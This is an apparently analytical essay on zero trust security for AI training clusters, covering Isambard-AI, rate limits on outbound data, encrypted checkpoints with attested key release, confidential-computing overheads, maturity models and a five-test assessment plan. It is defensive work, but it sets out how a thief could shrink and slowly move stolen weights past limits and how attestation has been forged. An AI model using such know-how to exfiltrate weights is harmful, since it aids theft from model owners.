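Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is a well-documented attempt to build an AI supercomputer on zero trust principles. In slides from November, Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) list 42 nodes with 168 GPUs in the first phase and 1,320 nodes with 5,280 GPUs in the second, or 5,448 GPUs in total. Only the first phase was running when they wrote their main paper on Isambard-AI's security, so the paper describes experience with about 3 per cent of the final machine's GPUs.

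Isambard's design follows NIST's zones for supercomputers. Logins, security services and the computing hardware are in separate zones, and permissions depend on a person's role. Researchers can sign in through their home institutions, which confirm their identity, while Isambard controls what they can use. Each then receives a time-limited SSH certificate, so a stolen one is useful only until it expires.

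Alam and colleagues also limited the damage that administrators can do. No single administrator has power over the entire system, so someone who takes over one administrative account doesn't automatically control every zone. Kill switches outside the system can cut off access, and an intruder who controls the cluster can't disable them from inside. But cutting the network to stop one stolen account would also shut out every other researcher, so the switches are a last resort.

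In the compute zone, by contrast, Alam and colleagues' design relies on a trusted network domain for speed and has its strongest checks at the zone boundaries. This fits their statement that, in the field generally, encryption is not yet widely adopted in high-performance networks and parallel file systems. Isambard-AI is best understood as a set of guarded enclaves. It is good evidence that a centre can apply zero trust to logins and administration on a large GPU system, but not that nodes can verify one another during training.

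Isambard-AI has grown to its full size since 2024. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) lists four 200-gigabit network links per node, so encrypting traffic at full speed would require every node to handle 100 gigabytes per second. Watson and colleagues have since tested separate virtual networks for Kubernetes jobs there, which brings the boundary closer to the individual job but doesn't encrypt the traffic.

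The login tools have spread to other organisations. According to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*, the centre has open-sourced its certificate authority and SSH connection manager. The national programme that includes Isambard-AI now supports hundreds of projects, including some from start-ups and government bodies, and creates accounts and permissions automatically within seconds of a project's approval. The article describes the login and portal software but doesn't mention encryption on the fabric. Separating jobs matters more with so many unrelated projects than it did on the first 168 GPUs.

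### Limits on outbound data

If the nodes inside an enclave trust one another, security depends heavily on controlling what can leave it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights. Several are familiar from other industries, such as requiring two people to authorise access to weights and letting only approved programs run on staff computers. Another, more specific to AI, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are large, so a thief has to move a conspicuous amount of data, and a low limit gives defenders time to notice and block the transfer.

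Limiting outbound traffic to 10 megabits per second would stretch the transfer of Solar Open's 204 gigabytes of weights to about 45 hours, compared with under three minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The limit would hardly affect training, because gradients and checkpoints stay inside. Finished models eventually have to leave, so operators need a separate, closely supervised way to export them.

A thief can shrink the weights first. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 cuts the file to 51 gigabytes, at some cost in quality, and the transfer to about 11 hours. A patient thief could also spread the transfer over the entire run. To keep 51 gigabytes from leaving in 54 days by the limit alone, an operator would have to allow no more than

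51 × 10^9 × 8 / (54 × 86,400) ≈ 87,000 bits per second,

which is too slow even for ordinary logs on many clusters. So the limit has to work together with detection, as Anthropic intends. It called its controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits until theft before detection became very difficult.

The limit's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on the nodes. Anthropic wants it to work "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". An intruder with root on every compute node would still have to get the data past the boundary. But the limit doesn't protect integrity, since an intruder can alter gradients or training data without sending anything out.

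The standard in Anthropic's accompanying report calls for "strong perimeters and access controls" around sensitive assets and covers criminal groups, corporate spies and some insiders. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. Sophisticated insiders include anyone with lasting access to systems that process weights and anyone who can request temporary access. Many cluster administrators and some researchers would fall into this group, and under this standard Anthropic does not claim that the boundary is enough to stop them.

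Hosting companies are a disputed case. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that the promise in Anthropic's security standard to resist corporate espionage must cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host Anthropic's weights, and that the company probably can't resist them. The argument is based on the policy's wording and the hosts' likely capabilities, and the post does not report a theft. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders and separation of its systems from others. Those controls may be good, but the partners run them, and the partners' staff are already inside the physical boundary.

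### What each adversary reaches

The table compares the designs on a cluster where file servers verify every user and apply the same boundaries as the fabric, PyTorch has its usual settings, and the attackers have no further software flaw to exploit.

| Design | Thief with a valid login | Intruder with root on one node | Malicious administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enclave for the cluster | The researcher's files, plus any job that accepts commands without authentication | Potentially every job's processes, weights and gradients | Potentially everything |
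| One enclave per tenant | The researcher's files, plus other open jobs of the same tenant | Potentially all the tenant's jobs | One tenant, or all of them if the administrator works for the provider |
| One enclave per job | The researcher's own jobs and files | That job's processes, weights and gradients | Any job to which the administrator can add a node |
| One encrypted enclave per job | The researcher's own jobs and files | That job's processes, weights and gradients | Any job whose key the administrator can obtain, but no readable data from a switch |
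| Verification at every node | The researcher's own jobs and files | What the node's approved partners send it or open to it, which may be all the weights | Any node whose identity and access rules the administrator can change |

Giving each job its own enclave doesn't protect against someone who has stolen a researcher's login, because the login still gives access to everything the researcher is allowed to use. Stricter checks between nodes don't change that. Short-lived certificates and limits on outbound data help more.

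The biggest improvement against an intruder on a node comes from replacing one cluster-wide enclave with an enclave for each job. Operators can do this now with InfiniBand partitions or Slingshot's virtual networks. Checks within a job are worth adding mainly when the job's nodes hold different parts of the model or run code of different origins. If a single run fills the cluster, an enclave per job adds little protection beyond the cluster's own boundary, and the money is probably better spent on securing the nodes and restricting what can leave the cluster.

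Changing the size of the enclave protects least against an administrator, because someone has to control the service that assigns nodes, keys and identities. Encryption stops a network technician from reading gradients off a switch, but the technician could still slow a job by tampering with congestion signals, which Ultra Ethernet doesn't authenticate. An operator has to divide control of job membership to restrain the person who holds it, for example by requiring a second administrator to approve any node that joins a running job outside the scheduler's normal process.

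## Releasing keys for model weights and checkpoints only under policy

On a cluster with default NFS or Lustre settings, an intruder with root on one node can copy other teams' checkpoints. If the training software encrypts each checkpoint before saving it, the intruder also needs a key to read it. The key management service releases that key only if the request meets a written policy.

The key service is an enforcement point that works even on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. Encryption also protects copies outside the firewall, such as those on a backup tape, a discarded disk or a thief's computer. Few access decisions are needed, since restarting a job on 2,048 nodes takes only 2,048 key releases.

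### Envelope encryption

Sending terabytes through a single service would be slow, so key services normally use envelope encryption, which involves two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. When a node saves its share of a checkpoint:

1. The node generates a random data key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.
2. It encrypts its share of the checkpoint with the data key.
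3. It sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it with the wrapping key. The wrapping key never leaves the service.
4. The node stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted file and erases the original from its memory.

To load the checkpoint, a node sends the wrapped data key back to the service, which checks the request against its release policy. If the request passes, the service unwraps the data key and returns it, and the node decrypts the file. Someone who copies the entire storage system gets every file and wrapped key but can't decrypt any of them.

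Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running finished models, observes that access now depends on permission under the service's policy rather than on "knowing the key". An administrator can change that permission without modifying the file. Replacing the wrapping key is also quick, because the service only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data keys.

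Giving each share its own data key limits the damage if one key leaks. It also reduces the amount of data encrypted under each key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are large enough to exceed what a cipher can safely encrypt under one key. Software has to split a multi-terabyte checkpoint anyway, because AES-GCM, the usual cipher for this work, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as a single message.

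### Crypto-shredding

With envelope encryption, an operator can delete data by destroying the wrapping key, which is called crypto-shredding. Nobody can then recover the data keys, so every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including stolen ones. Overwriting the 510 terabytes that Lablup's cluster accumulated would take about 14 hours at 10 gigabytes per second and would miss any copies elsewhere. Crypto-shredding doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted, and an operator who wants to delete some checkpoints and keep others needs separate wrapping keys for them.

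In Lee's account of the September 2025 meeting of government supercomputing centres, the strictly protected compute area described earlier comes with strong key management and crypto-shredding. But he also says the community should produce standard procedures for crypto-shredding and patterns for connecting key services, which suggests that some centres were using these methods before there was a common way to do it.

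Lee also mentions self-encrypting drives, which protect the data on a drive that someone removes from the building. They don't stop a hostile node from reading the data, because a running drive decrypts data for any request that the file server accepts.

Losing the only wrapping key could accidentally crypto-shred a training run's checkpoints, making all of them unreadable. At two dollars per GPU-hour, 54 days on 16,384 GPUs cost about $42 million. An operator can keep copies of the key in secure hardware at several sites, or split it into parts that several people must combine. But *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), rules out key recovery systems at the highest of its five security levels. A thief could also use such a system to get the key. For an unfinished training run, losing the key may well be a greater risk than having it stolen.

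### Attested release

A release policy is only as good as the evidence about who is asking. If the service accepts a certificate stored on the node, an intruder with root can present the same certificate from hostile software. Attested release also requires signed evidence of the machine's state. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange for a machine that runs a finished model. On a training node it would work like this:

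1. As the node starts, its hardware records fingerprints of the firmware and software.
2. The approved software creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays on the node, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
4. The node sends the report and the wrapped data key to the key service.
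5. The service verifies the signature, compares the fingerprints with approved values and checks the rest of the policy.
6. It unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the node's temporary public key and sends it back.

Only the machine that produced the report can decrypt the response, so an attacker who records the report and resends it later gets a data key they can't decrypt.

The key's safety after step 6 depends on the hardware. An ordinary node can attest with its security chip, but it then keeps the data key in ordinary memory, where anyone who later gains root can read it.

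Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the hardware protects even from the machine's operating system. In Intel's TDX, the TEE is a whole virtual machine. The processor signs a report on the software the virtual machine started with, and the GPU signs a separate report on itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after attestation succeeds. A release policy should require both reports, because otherwise a protected virtual machine could receive the key and then load the weights onto an unprotected GPU.

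Both reports rely on keys that the manufacturers certify. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users of such systems still have to trust the company that made the hardware.

### What NVIDIA's systems protect

NVIDIA has offered confidential computing for three generations of GPUs. Eight-GPU servers built on Hopper, the oldest generation, use a mode NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, after the connection between the processor and the GPUs. For Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but this figure is for running finished models, not training them.

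Asad and Grunseid also measured training, on one server with eight Blackwell GPUs. With confidential computing on, the hardware encrypted data and commands between the processor and the GPUs, and NVLink traffic between GPUs. A training step took 13 per cent longer for a conventional model with 41 billion parameters, and 11 per cent longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. When the conventional model used 8-bit numbers to speed up its calculations, the increase was 24 per cent. Nearly all the extra time went into encrypted collective operations, while the GPUs' own calculations ran at full speed.

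A 13 per cent slowdown would add about a week to a 54-day run, which some owners would accept to protect a valuable model. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared the same machine with the protection on and off. They did not test whether the protection resists attack.

The bigger obstacle is traffic between servers. RDMA on a training cluster normally lets a network card read GPU memory directly, but the tested system doesn't allow this when confidential computing is on. Each gradient has to go from the GPU to its own server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this route, but they found that a GPU could exchange only about 10 gigabytes per second with its processor in this mode, while a 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 gigabytes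 per second. At 10 gigabytes per second, the one-gigabyte AllReduce from earlier would take at least 200 milliseconds instead of 40. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) focuses on gradient exchanges because they move a lot of data and happen more often than the processor-to-GPU transfers that earlier studies measured.

A newer standard, TDISP, would let the network card join the protected environment and restore direct transfers. It wasn't available on the tested system.

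NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin, enlarges the protected area. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that covers a rack's 72 GPUs, its 36 CPUs and the links between them. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the company calls this the first rack-scale TEE and says it covers training data as well as models and inference. A job that spans many racks would also need fast, protected traffic between racks.

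On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers at outside cloud companies. NVIDIA says the model's owner operates and verifies these machines, which keeps the hosting company "outside the trusted boundary". If this holds in practice, it would help with one of the hardest cases, an administrator who works for the host.

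### A policy for one checkpoint

Suppose a company is training a model on 2,048 nodes and has just saved the checkpoint for step 200,000. Each node's share has its own data key. A release policy could look like this:

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Job | The request comes from this training job or its automatic restart, and the scheduler has assigned this share to this node | Statement signed by the scheduler |
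| Software image | The operating system, container and training code match versions that two engineers approved | Fingerprints in the attestation report |
| Machine state | The processor and all eight GPUs have approved firmware, with debugging off | Fresh reports from the processor and each GPU |
| Time | The run's authorisation is less than seven days old | The key service's clock |
| Human approval | Two managers authorised the run, and two people must separately approve any release outside it | Signed approvals |

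With the job condition, a thief who has a researcher's password can't just download the file and request its key. The condition requires the scheduler to sign its statements with a key that exists only on the scheduler, because an intruder with root on any node could forge statements signed with the cluster's shared MUNGE key.

People approve the run instead of each restart, because a job this size may fail every few hours, including at night. Key releases for other purposes are rarer and riskier. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve every full copy of the weights at its third security level and above. The company could apply the same rule whenever someone wants to evaluate the checkpoint on another cluster or export the finished model.

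The machine condition also helps when a manufacturer announces a firmware flaw. The company removes that version from the approved list, and affected nodes get no keys at the next restart. It should remove flawed software versions too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can start an old version with a known flaw, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to get at the weights. A research team that changes its code every day will approve hundreds of versions, so the approvals should expire.

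#### Who can change the policy

A malicious administrator would probably edit the policy rather than attack the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a company's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights and their wrapping key, then gains permission to decrypt with "a simple policy edit".

The key service can run in three places. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider's staff or someone using a stolen administrator account may be able to bypass the rules. A service on the model owner's own machine keeps the keys from the provider, but the owner has to build it securely and verify attestation reports correctly, and the owner's administrators still control it. A service inside a TEE can keep the keys from both the provider and the owner's administrators, but it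 is difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage. This is a serious drawback for training, since the keys have to survive the crashes that force a restart.

Wherever the service runs, no single person should be able to loosen the policy. RAND proposes a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that gives access to weights, so that several people have time to notice a malicious change. The same delay would suit policy changes that let more people or machines receive keys, but changes that withdraw access should take effect immediately.

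### What encryption costs

Take a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Its checkpoint might need 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight itself, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the training method maintains. That gives

405 × 10^9 × 14 bytes ≈ 5.7 terabytes.

Spread over 2,048 nodes, this is about 2.8 gigabytes per node. If each node encrypts 2 gigabytes per second, it needs

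2.8 / 2 ≈ 1.4 seconds.

The assumed encryption speed is conservative. Asad and Grunseid report that one processor core can encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes per second, which would cut the time to 0.2 seconds. Even at the slower speed, with all GPUs waiting, each save would use about 6.4 extra GPU-hours, or $13. If the job saves a checkpoint every two and a half hours, the delay takes less than 0.02 per cent of its time. The delay could be close to zero if the nodes encrypt the data in main memory after the GPUs resume training.

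This depends on the nodes sharing the work. A single gateway encrypting the whole checkpoint at 2 gigabytes per second would need 47 minutes.

Attested release adds some time at each restart. For 2,048 nodes, the key service has to verify one report from each node's processor and one from each of its eight GPUs, or 2,048 × 9 = 18,432 reports. At an assumed 10 milliseconds each, that takes about three minutes on one core, or six seconds on 32 cores. This delay is a weak reason for leaving checkpoints unencrypted. Maintaining the list of approved software and keeping the key service available are harder problems.

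### When the key service is down

A job can't restart from an encrypted checkpoint if no node can get the key. If failures occur every 2.8 hours on average, as in Meta's run, a six-hour outage of the key service has about an 88 per cent chance of coinciding with at least one failure.

Running copies of the service at several sites makes an outage less likely, but each copy is another place to steal keys from. Nodes could also keep their latest data keys in memory, so that only replacement nodes would need to request them. The job would then recover faster, but most of its nodes would restart without a policy check.

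Saving checkpoints doesn't have to depend on the service. If the wrapping key is a public key, each node can wrap its own data keys and keep saving checkpoints during an outage. Only the service has the matching private key, so a job still needs the service to load a checkpoint.

This arrangement also lets operators keep the key service offline except when someone needs the weights, a precaution that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models. For inference, that may mean connecting it only when a server loads the model. A large training job would need it several times a day at unpredictable hours, so the connection would have to be automatic, and an attacker might also be able to trigger it.

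### After the key is released

The key service has no control over the weights once a node has decrypted them. With confidential computing, even an intruder with root has to break into the approved software or get it to output the weights.

Software that receives a decryption key is much easier to restrict when it only runs a finished model. RAND's fourth security level requires audited code that decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs nothing except the model's response. Training code can't follow this rule because it must write out new weights. A small change could make a program that saves encrypted checkpoints save an unencrypted one somewhere else. If two engineers approve that change without noticing what it does, the node will still pass attestation and receive its key.

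Approved software may also run unapproved code. An attacker could, for example, use PyTorch's distributed package to take over a process on a node that has just passed attestation. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software. Operators therefore have to combine key release with separate networks for each job and limits on outbound data.

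Attestation can also fail. In 2025, researchers used inexpensive equipment on the memory connections of up-to-date servers to extract signing keys and forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access, so it is most relevant to rented machines and malicious data-centre staff. RAND requires protection against physical attacks before a TEE counts towards its fourth security level, and noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet have this protection.

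Encryption keeps an intruder on one node from reading other teams' checkpoints, or old models that no running job has permission to load.

### Training or inference

Much of the published work on key release is about finished models. For example, an NVIDIA reference design for deploying models uses a "Key Broker Service" to send the key into protected memory after attestation. OpenAI has written about both deployment and training. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposed that weights stay encrypted until they reach an attested GPU, and that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties be able to decrypt them. It called the technology "still nascent" and presented this as a goal for research and investment. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) described OpenAI's actual training clusters, where key management services held credentials and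 other secrets. Access to storage containing weights required approval from several people and expired unless renewed.

| Source | Proposal or practice | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, levels 2 and 3 | Encrypted weights, keys in a key management service, group approval for full copies | Both |
| RAND, level 4 | Confidential computing, with a key that never leaves the TEE | Worded for inference |
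| OpenAI, May 2024 | Decryption only on attested, authorised GPUs | Both, as a proposal |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Key management for secrets, group approval and expiring access for weight storage | Training, in use at the time |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Attested key release, step by step | Inference only |
| NVIDIA | Key release into protected memory after attestation | Inference |
| Lee | Key management and crypto-shredding | Government supercomputing in general |

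The June 2024 description is the best evidence here about a working AI training cluster, and it doesn't mention attested key release. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief later called for secure execution paths in processors and AI chips, but this is also a proposal.

A company that moves checkpoints between systems with different kinds of chip needs a key-release rule for each system. If one rule has to accept weaker evidence about the machine, a thief will try to get the key through that system. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and Google's did not yet support confidential computing when the post was written.

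## How to tell whether a cluster is zero trust

A company might call its cluster zero trust because it releases checkpoint keys only to attested nodes, or just because it has put a new gateway in front of its login nodes. NVIDIA uses the term for a setting on its DPUs, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium uses it for its encrypted network design. According to *From Zero to One Hundred*, a scholarly article on zero trust in business, some people see zero trust as a new security standard and others as a way to market existing practices.

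### The charge that it is only a slogan

A critic could put the case against the label like this:

1. Vendors and operators apply it to single products, login gateways and whole clusters alike.
2. No observation of a cluster would prove the label wrong.
3. A description that nothing could prove wrong gives no information.
4. So calling a cluster zero trust says nothing about it.

The first premise is true. The second is nearly true of the label "zero trust" by itself, because SP 800-207 leaves so much open that an operator can argue that almost any cluster meets it.

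But the second premise fails once an operator makes a more specific claim. "Network location gives no right of access" is a principle, and a Lustre server in its default mode breaks it whenever it accepts a user identity because a node supplied it. An architecture is one organisation's plan for applying the principle. It might include a rule that only nodes of the same job can connect to its ranks, which anyone with a node outside the job can test by trying to connect. A product is only a component of the plan. A company can buy a DPU for every node and still run them all in the mode that lets host traffic bypass their controls.

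Haddock (2025) writes in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing* that high-security systems have used zero trust for decades. The term is meaningful even if the practices are old, because a cluster can fail to follow them.

An operator can write an undemanding plan and follow it perfectly, so a test result should state what happened as well as whether it matched the plan. For example, a finding that someone with root on one node could run code in every other job is useful whether or not the owner calls the cluster zero trust.

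### CISA's maturity model

The *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), published by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is a scale for measuring an organisation's progress towards zero trust. It has five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Each pillar has four stages: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. At the Traditional stage, staff set up access by hand and limit privileges only when they first set it up. At the Optimal stage, automated systems grant access each time someone needs it and adjust it as conditions change.

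CISA wrote the stages for whole agencies, so an operator has to translate them. For network segmentation, the translation could look like this:

| Stage | CISA's description, shortened | Possible equivalent on a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Large segments with few limits inside them | All jobs share one fabric partition |
| Initial | Isolation of critical workloads begins | The most valuable training run has its own partition |
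| Advanced | Isolation extends to more machines and applications | Every job has its own partition |
| Optimal | Connections open only when needed, and only as widely as needed | The scheduler creates and removes each partition, and each rank can reach only the partners it needs |

A cluster with common default settings is at the Traditional stage here, however good its login gateway is, though it could reach the Advanced stage for identity. CISA lets each pillar progress at its own pace and sets no overall pass mark, so reporting only the best pillar is misleading.

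Under CISA's criteria, a cluster's unencrypted fabric could count as Advanced in the network pillar and Traditional in the data pillar. The network pillar's Advanced stage requires encryption of all "applicable" traffic, and an operator might decide that RDMA isn't applicable. The data pillar expects encryption of all data in transit as early as the Initial stage, without that exception.

An agency reaches the Optimal stage for accessible applications by making all applicable ones available to authorised users over open public networks. This suits a web portal with a strong login, but doing the same with Ray or PyTorch's distributed package would expose software that its developers tell users to isolate.

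CISA also expects organisations at the Advanced stage to change their secrets regularly. A site could meet this requirement by replacing its MUNGE key every month, but anyone with root on a node could still use the current key to pose as any user.

CISA describes its *Zero Trust Maturity Model* as a general guide, not a strict set of requirements. By August 2025 the model's web page had a banner warning that archived content may be out of date, but a month later CISA still listed the model as one of many possible roadmaps.

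### The Defense Department's list

The Department of Defense uses a list of activities instead of stages. FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026) counts 152 of them, 91 for the target level due in 2027 and 61 for a later, advanced level. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts them into five phases, which organisations can adapt to their own systems.

The list is easier to check than CISA's stages because each activity has stated outcomes. A cluster may already have completed some of the activities. For example, one target activity is to separate control, management and data traffic, and many clusters have separate networks for management and for the GPUs.

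The division between the two levels is less helpful. The target level includes giving machines certificates, but only the advanced level requires machines to authenticate to one another with them. Separating individual processes on a host is also an advanced activity. A defence centre could arguably reach the target level while its compute nodes still accept one another's connections without authenticating them.

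Protecting data in transit is a target activity. Its outcomes cover data shared with coalition partners, data that crosses system boundaries, and traffic between components of an architecture. If a whole supercomputer counts as one component, as it does in NIST's draft overlay, gradients never travel between components, and an operator could complete the activity without encrypting them.

### NIST's practice guide

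NIST's practice guide SP 1800-35, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025), shows organisations how to build a zero trust architecture. NIST says that 24 vendors took part and that the guide contains 19 example implementations built with commercial products. The guide doesn't grade systems, so it can't produce a score for a cluster.

NIST's *Introduction to the Guide* limits the scope to conventional, general-purpose enterprise IT, such as laptops, desktops and servers. A supercomputing centre could adapt the guide's examples for its login nodes and web portals, but it would have to design its own controls for the fabric. Because the examples use commercial products, a careless reader could mistake buying the products for building the architecture.

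### What the yardsticks miss on a compute node

Some requirements have no meaning on a compute node, while others apply but achieve less than they would on a laptop.

| Requirement | Source | On a compute node |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous checks with a second login factor | CISA, Optimal | No meaning: nobody is there to respond |
| Biometric login | Department of Defense, advanced | No meaning |
| Rules for employees' own phones and laptops | Department of Defense, target | No meaning |
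| Software that detects attacks on each machine | Department of Defense, target | Works for files and programs, but can't see RDMA writes |
| Control over which programs may run | Department of Defense, target | Hard to combine with researchers writing their own code |
| Certificates for connections between machines | Department of Defense, advanced | Useful whenever two ranks connect |

CISA's device and network criteria, and the Defense Department's activities on the same subjects, don't mention three important items: RDMA, GPU firmware and the scheduler's shared key. General wording covers some of this. CISA counts a server's hardware and firmware as part of the device, so a careful assessor would include its GPUs, but a less careful one could record the operating system version, mark the server as compliant and never check the firmware on its eight GPUs.

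An operator can fill these gaps by adding three questions to either yardstick. Does the network card tie each memory key to one connection? Does the node's attestation include every GPU? Can someone use one node's scheduler credential to act on behalf of users on another node? An assessor can answer each by examining the machine.

### A proposal to stay at the lowest stage

Tyson Macaulay and Daksha Bhasker published a paper applying CISA's five pillars to supercomputers. According to *Zero Trust Architecture in HPC and AI Environments* (2025), the University of British Columbia's announcement of a talk about the paper, they concluded that the Traditional stage is the most suitable. CISA treats that stage as the starting point for moving towards zero trust, so they are in effect advising supercomputing centres to stay at that stage.

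The reasons come from interviews with supercomputer owners and experts. As Haddock summarises them, the Optimal stage for identity would probably cost too much and make the machines harder to use. Automated device checks could raise false alarms and interrupt jobs. Encrypting traffic between all of a job's processes would require expensive key management and skilled staff. Constantly reassessing applications would slow them down, and protecting data while the machine computes on it would add long delays.

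These are good reasons not to aim for the Optimal stage everywhere, but much weaker reasons to reject the Initial and Advanced stages. Giving each job its own virtual network meets much of what the Advanced stage requires for segmentation, and it barely affected traffic speed in the Slingshot tests described earlier. Isambard-AI's short-lived certificates go beyond the Traditional stage for identity, and researchers use them every day.

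In interviews, experts also describe the burdens they expect, which may differ from measured ones. The confidential-computing measurements described earlier give some support to the objection to protecting data in use, because they showed a substantial slowdown. However, an owner could accept that slowdown only for its most valuable model.

### Five tests

An operator can learn more by trying to break the rules on a small part of the cluster. Suppose two test users, A and B, belong to different projects. Each trains a worthless model on two nodes, so a mistake can't expose a real one. Reserving four eight-GPU nodes for a week at two dollars per GPU-hour costs

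4 × 8 × 168 × $2 = $10,752.

Before the tests begin, the operator writes down the expected results. The tester then does the following:

1. Logs in as A and lists everything A can read, run or connect to.
2. Takes root on one of A's nodes and tries to act as B towards the scheduler and file servers, and to connect to B's ranks.
3. Revokes A's access while A has an open session, a running job and a storage credential, and times how long each one keeps working.
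4. Lists every type of connection that the jobs use, then tries to open each one without a valid credential.
5. Asks one administrator to release the key to B's model, add a node to B's job and delete the records of both actions, without help from anyone else.

The cluster fails the first test if the list includes B's files, the ports of B's job or the management network. The list should also include A's legitimate access, because a thief with A's login would have that too.

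In the second test, the tester should record how much of A's model reaches the compromised node, since this is how much of it a single break-in could expose. The whole model may reach the node, which isn't a failure of access control because the node belongs to A's job. If the tester can act as B, that is a clear failure, and the tester should expect it on a cluster with a shared MUNGE key.

The third test gives a separate time for each kind of access, and the operator should report the longest. An account might lose its login immediately and its Kerberos ticket after ten hours, while a connection between two ranks lasts until the job ends 54 days later. The claim "We revoke access immediately" would then be true only of the login. If the company has decided that a job may continue after its owner loses access, it should include this in the expected results.

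For the fourth test, the tester needs to record why each attempt fails. A network partition may block a connection to a PyTorch port that would otherwise accept commands from anyone. The partition protects the port, but the port still has no authentication, which the tester can confirm by trying again from inside the partition. The tester should report a list of connections rather than a percentage, because authentication on 99 per cent of connections means little if the remaining 1 per cent let strangers run code.

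This test is also quick to repeat across the whole cluster. Trying 20 ports on each of the other 2,047 nodes takes 2,047 × 20 = 40,940 attempts, or about 41 seconds at 1,000 attempts per second. An operator could run it every night and find out the next morning whether a software update has opened a port.

The cluster fails the fifth test if the administrator succeeds. If she can complete the first two actions but not delete the records, the company would at least find out afterwards, though she may already have copied the model.

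### Isambard-AI from the outside

Alam and colleagues have published enough about Isambard-AI to predict some of the results. The table is based on their description of the first phase, and its last column lists what an outsider would still need to find out.

| Test | What the description supports | Unknown from outside |
|---|---|---|
| One valid login | A researcher gets a separate Linux account for each of her projects, and one certificate covers all her active projects | Whether her jobs can connect to other people's jobs |
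| Control of one node | Management has its own network, and no account has root on every service | Whether nodes share a scheduler key, and whether file servers trust the user IDs that nodes send |
| Revocation | Staff can cut off a flagged user's SSH connection immediately | How long certificates last, and what happens to jobs already running |
| Connections without authentication | Connections from outside need a time-limited token or certificate | Which connections between compute nodes need one |
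| Administrator acting alone | Administrators need a hardware key and hold time-limited roles on particular services | Which actions, if any, need a second person |

The separate accounts protect one project from faulty or malicious code in another, even when the same person belongs to both. They give less protection if someone steals that person's certificate, because the thief can use it to log in to all of her accounts.

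The paper's description is strongest on administrators. Alam and colleagues planned for about 20 administrators, and at least one person has to confirm a new administrator's identity. The university's central IT service, not the Isambard team, manages the programs that forward logs from the login nodes and SSH gateways to an outside monitoring company, so a single Isambard administrator would find it harder to hide what she did on those machines. The paper doesn't describe the same arrangement for compute nodes.

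Alam and colleagues also write that all data flowing through their design is encrypted. The design they illustrate covers logins, administration and monitoring. Elsewhere they say that encryption and tenant separation within the supercomputer itself were still in progress, so this claim probably doesn't cover gradients sent over the fabric. The summary of the zero trust architecture in their slides likewise includes zones and role-based access but not traffic between nodes.

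The later Kubernetes trial on Isambard-AI answers part of the second and fourth tests, but only for an attacker without root on the node.

The 2024 paper reports a test of the login system in which 45 people at a workshop ran notebooks at the same time. This shows the system can handle many legitimate users, but not that it keeps intruders out. The team also planned an independent assessment against the Cyber Assessment Framework from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, followed by certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both would add useful evidence, although an assessor could approve the computing centre's procedures without trying to attack a neighbouring job from a compromised node.

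### What outside testers have found

The US Department of Energy has long used red teams, which attack a site as a real adversary would. In 2009 it explained that an announced inspection gives a fuller picture of a site's weaknesses and management, while a red team looks for a weakness that would let an attacker in. The red team also tests whether staff detect and report the attack.

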